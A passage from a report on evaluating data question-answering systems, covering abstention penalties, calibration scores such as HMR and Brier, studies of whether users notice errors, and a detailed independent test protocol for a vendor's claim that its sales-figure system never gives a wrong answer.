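An answer with probability $p$ of being right then adds $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, while a refusal adds none. Answering is worthwhile only when $p > c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 90 percent for a penalty of 9, and 99 percent for a penalty of 99. The user can therefore choose the penalty based on how sure the system should be before it answers.

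The table compares three imaginary systems on 1,000 questions that all have answers.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 850 | 150 | 0 | 850 | 700 | −500 | −14,000 |
| Declines some | 780 | 20 | 200 | 780 | 760 | 600 | −1,200 |
| Declines most | 399 | 1 | 600 | 399 | 398 | 390 | 300 |

Each system scores highest under at least one penalty for wrong answers, so the buyer has to choose the penalty before seeing the results. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, which rewards a model for answering even when it is only 60 percent sure. If the test includes questions without a correct answer, the tester can also give a point for declining them.

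Scores for stated confidence have their own problems. The NTCIR-19 evaluation, in which the film system took part, uses the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR). Let $U$ be the average confidence on right answers, from 0 to 1, and let $O$ be the average of 1 minus the confidence on wrong answers. Then

$$\text{HMR} = \frac{2UO}{U+O}.$$

A system scores well on HMR if it is confident when right and doubtful when wrong. A system that gets every answer wrong and always states zero confidence therefore has a perfect score of 1, as Knafou and colleagues point out. This weakness affected the rankings. Twelve runs scored higher on HMR than the team's most accurate official run, and six of them got fewer than 70 percent of the questions right.

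Knafou and colleagues propose multiplying HMR by accuracy, so that the always-wrong system scores zero. They also suggest adding questions that the documents cannot answer. A system that searched and found nothing could then earn credit for low confidence, and even a system that answered every answerable question correctly would be tested for overconfidence.

Even after multiplying by accuracy, HMR can still penalize calibrated probabilities, because it measures separation between right and wrong answers. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated, but its HMR is only 0.18. If it gave every answer 0.5 instead, its HMR would rise to 0.5, even though that confidence would be too low.

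The Brier score avoids this. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The system scores 0.09 with its accurate label and 0.25 with the label of 0.5. But an always-wrong system with zero confidence still gets a perfect score, because its confidence is accurate.

A vendor should report the answer rate, the error rate among answers, calibration, and discrimination, along with the number of questions each is based on, because no single score is enough. If a test finds no errors, it cannot measure discrimination, and the vendor should say so.

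These figures also need a breakdown by question type. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy moderately well on one set of 24 questions. On another set of 12, it gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, although the grader marked only eight answers right. A system that sent answers with confidence below 80 to a person would have sent none of those 12. The test was small, the model is old, and at least one answer marked wrong was correct but included a middle initial missing from the answer key. Still, good calibration on one kind of question did not carry over to the other.

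### Errors that users notice

Wu argues that ordinary accuracy does not measure the main advantage of a template system, which is that its failures are easier to see. To test this, Wu proposes giving the same questions to a template system and to one in which a language model writes the query, then counting how often users notice errors. Wu knows of no such study, so the claim rests only on reasoning about the design.

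The count should include the errors that users miss. Suppose a template system gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and users notice 10, while another system gives 15 and users notice one. The other system is more accurate, but it leaves 14 errors unnoticed, compared with 10 for the template system. Rewarding systems for the number of errors users notice would favour a system that makes many obvious mistakes.

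The study would have to resemble real work, because people who know they are looking for errors will read more carefully than a sales manager preparing for a meeting. A better design would ask participants to make decisions with the figures, without telling them how many are wrong, and record when participants question one. The researchers should also count the right answers that participants reject and measure the extra time they spend on confirmations and refusals. If either system makes too few errors to compare, the researchers can plant some.

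### A protocol for one vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor claims, "Our system never gives a wrong figure for the weekly unit sales of any listed product in any listed store, and it answers at least 90 percent of such questions. It declines all other questions." As in the earlier example, the covered set contains 52 million questions.

The vendor and the buyer first give an independent tester the exact version of the system and the lists of products, stores and weeks. They also agree on what counts as wrong. In this test, a figure is wrong if it differs from the one the user wanted, even if the user confirmed a mistaken restatement of the request. A vendor who does not accept responsibility for those misunderstandings has to make a narrower claim before the test starts.

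The tester then runs all 52 million formal questions and compares the results with totals that a separate team calculated from the stores' till records. This can reveal faulty templates and bad data, but it does not test how the system interprets users' messages.

The tester recruits sales staff from many stores. Each person selects a product, a store and a week from the lists, records the choice, and then asks the system for the figure in their own words. This fixes the right answer before the system responds. The staff ask 3,400 covered questions in total, and the vendor sees none of them in advance. The tester runs the system on computers the vendor cannot access, so the questions stay hidden.

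The questions should be about the buyer's own data. Wu cites research in which one type of system solved 91.2 percent of the tasks on Spider, a standard database test, but only 21.3 percent on Spider 2.0, which uses large industrial databases. Current models may do better on both, but a good score on a public test is weak evidence about an unfamiliar database.

A program compares the figures with the till records. Two graders with no financial interest in the result read the full replies, because a reply can give the right number for the wrong week. They work separately, and a third person settles disagreements. The tester also mixes in replies already known to be wrong and counts how many the graders miss.

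The tester also asks 300 boundary questions, 100 questions with false premises, and 200 covered questions in three wordings each. The tester keeps these results separate from the main error rate because the questions were chosen to provoke errors. On a copy of the system, the tester then alters 20 sales records, plants faults in 20 templates and disables the release check 20 times. Any fault that goes undetected refutes the vendor's claims about that safeguard, even if the system made no mistakes in the main test.

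Everyone agrees in advance what each result would mean:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One wrong figure for a covered question, in any part of the test without planted faults | "Never" is false |
| An answer rate below 89 percent in the main test, which allows one point for chance | The answer-rate claim is false |
| A sales figure in reply to a question outside the covered set | The promise to decline is false |
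| No wrong figures in 3,000 or more answers to staff | The error rate on such questions is probably below 0.1 percent, but "never" remains unproved |

The vendor cannot exclude a question after seeing the answer. If the system fails and the vendor repairs it, the next test needs new questions, and the published report has to include both tests. The report also gives the system's version and settings, the number of questions of each kind and every change to the marking rules.

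After release, the tester draws 50 answers at random each week and asks the users what they wanted to know. Complaints are not enough, because users do not report errors they fail to notice. If an update raises the error rate to 2 percent, the chance of sampling at least one error is 64 percent after one week and 95 percent after three. The buyer can find errors sooner by running the full set of 52 million formal questions before each update goes live. If either check finds a wrong figure, the vendor withdraws the word "never" and suspends the affected template until someone has found the cause.
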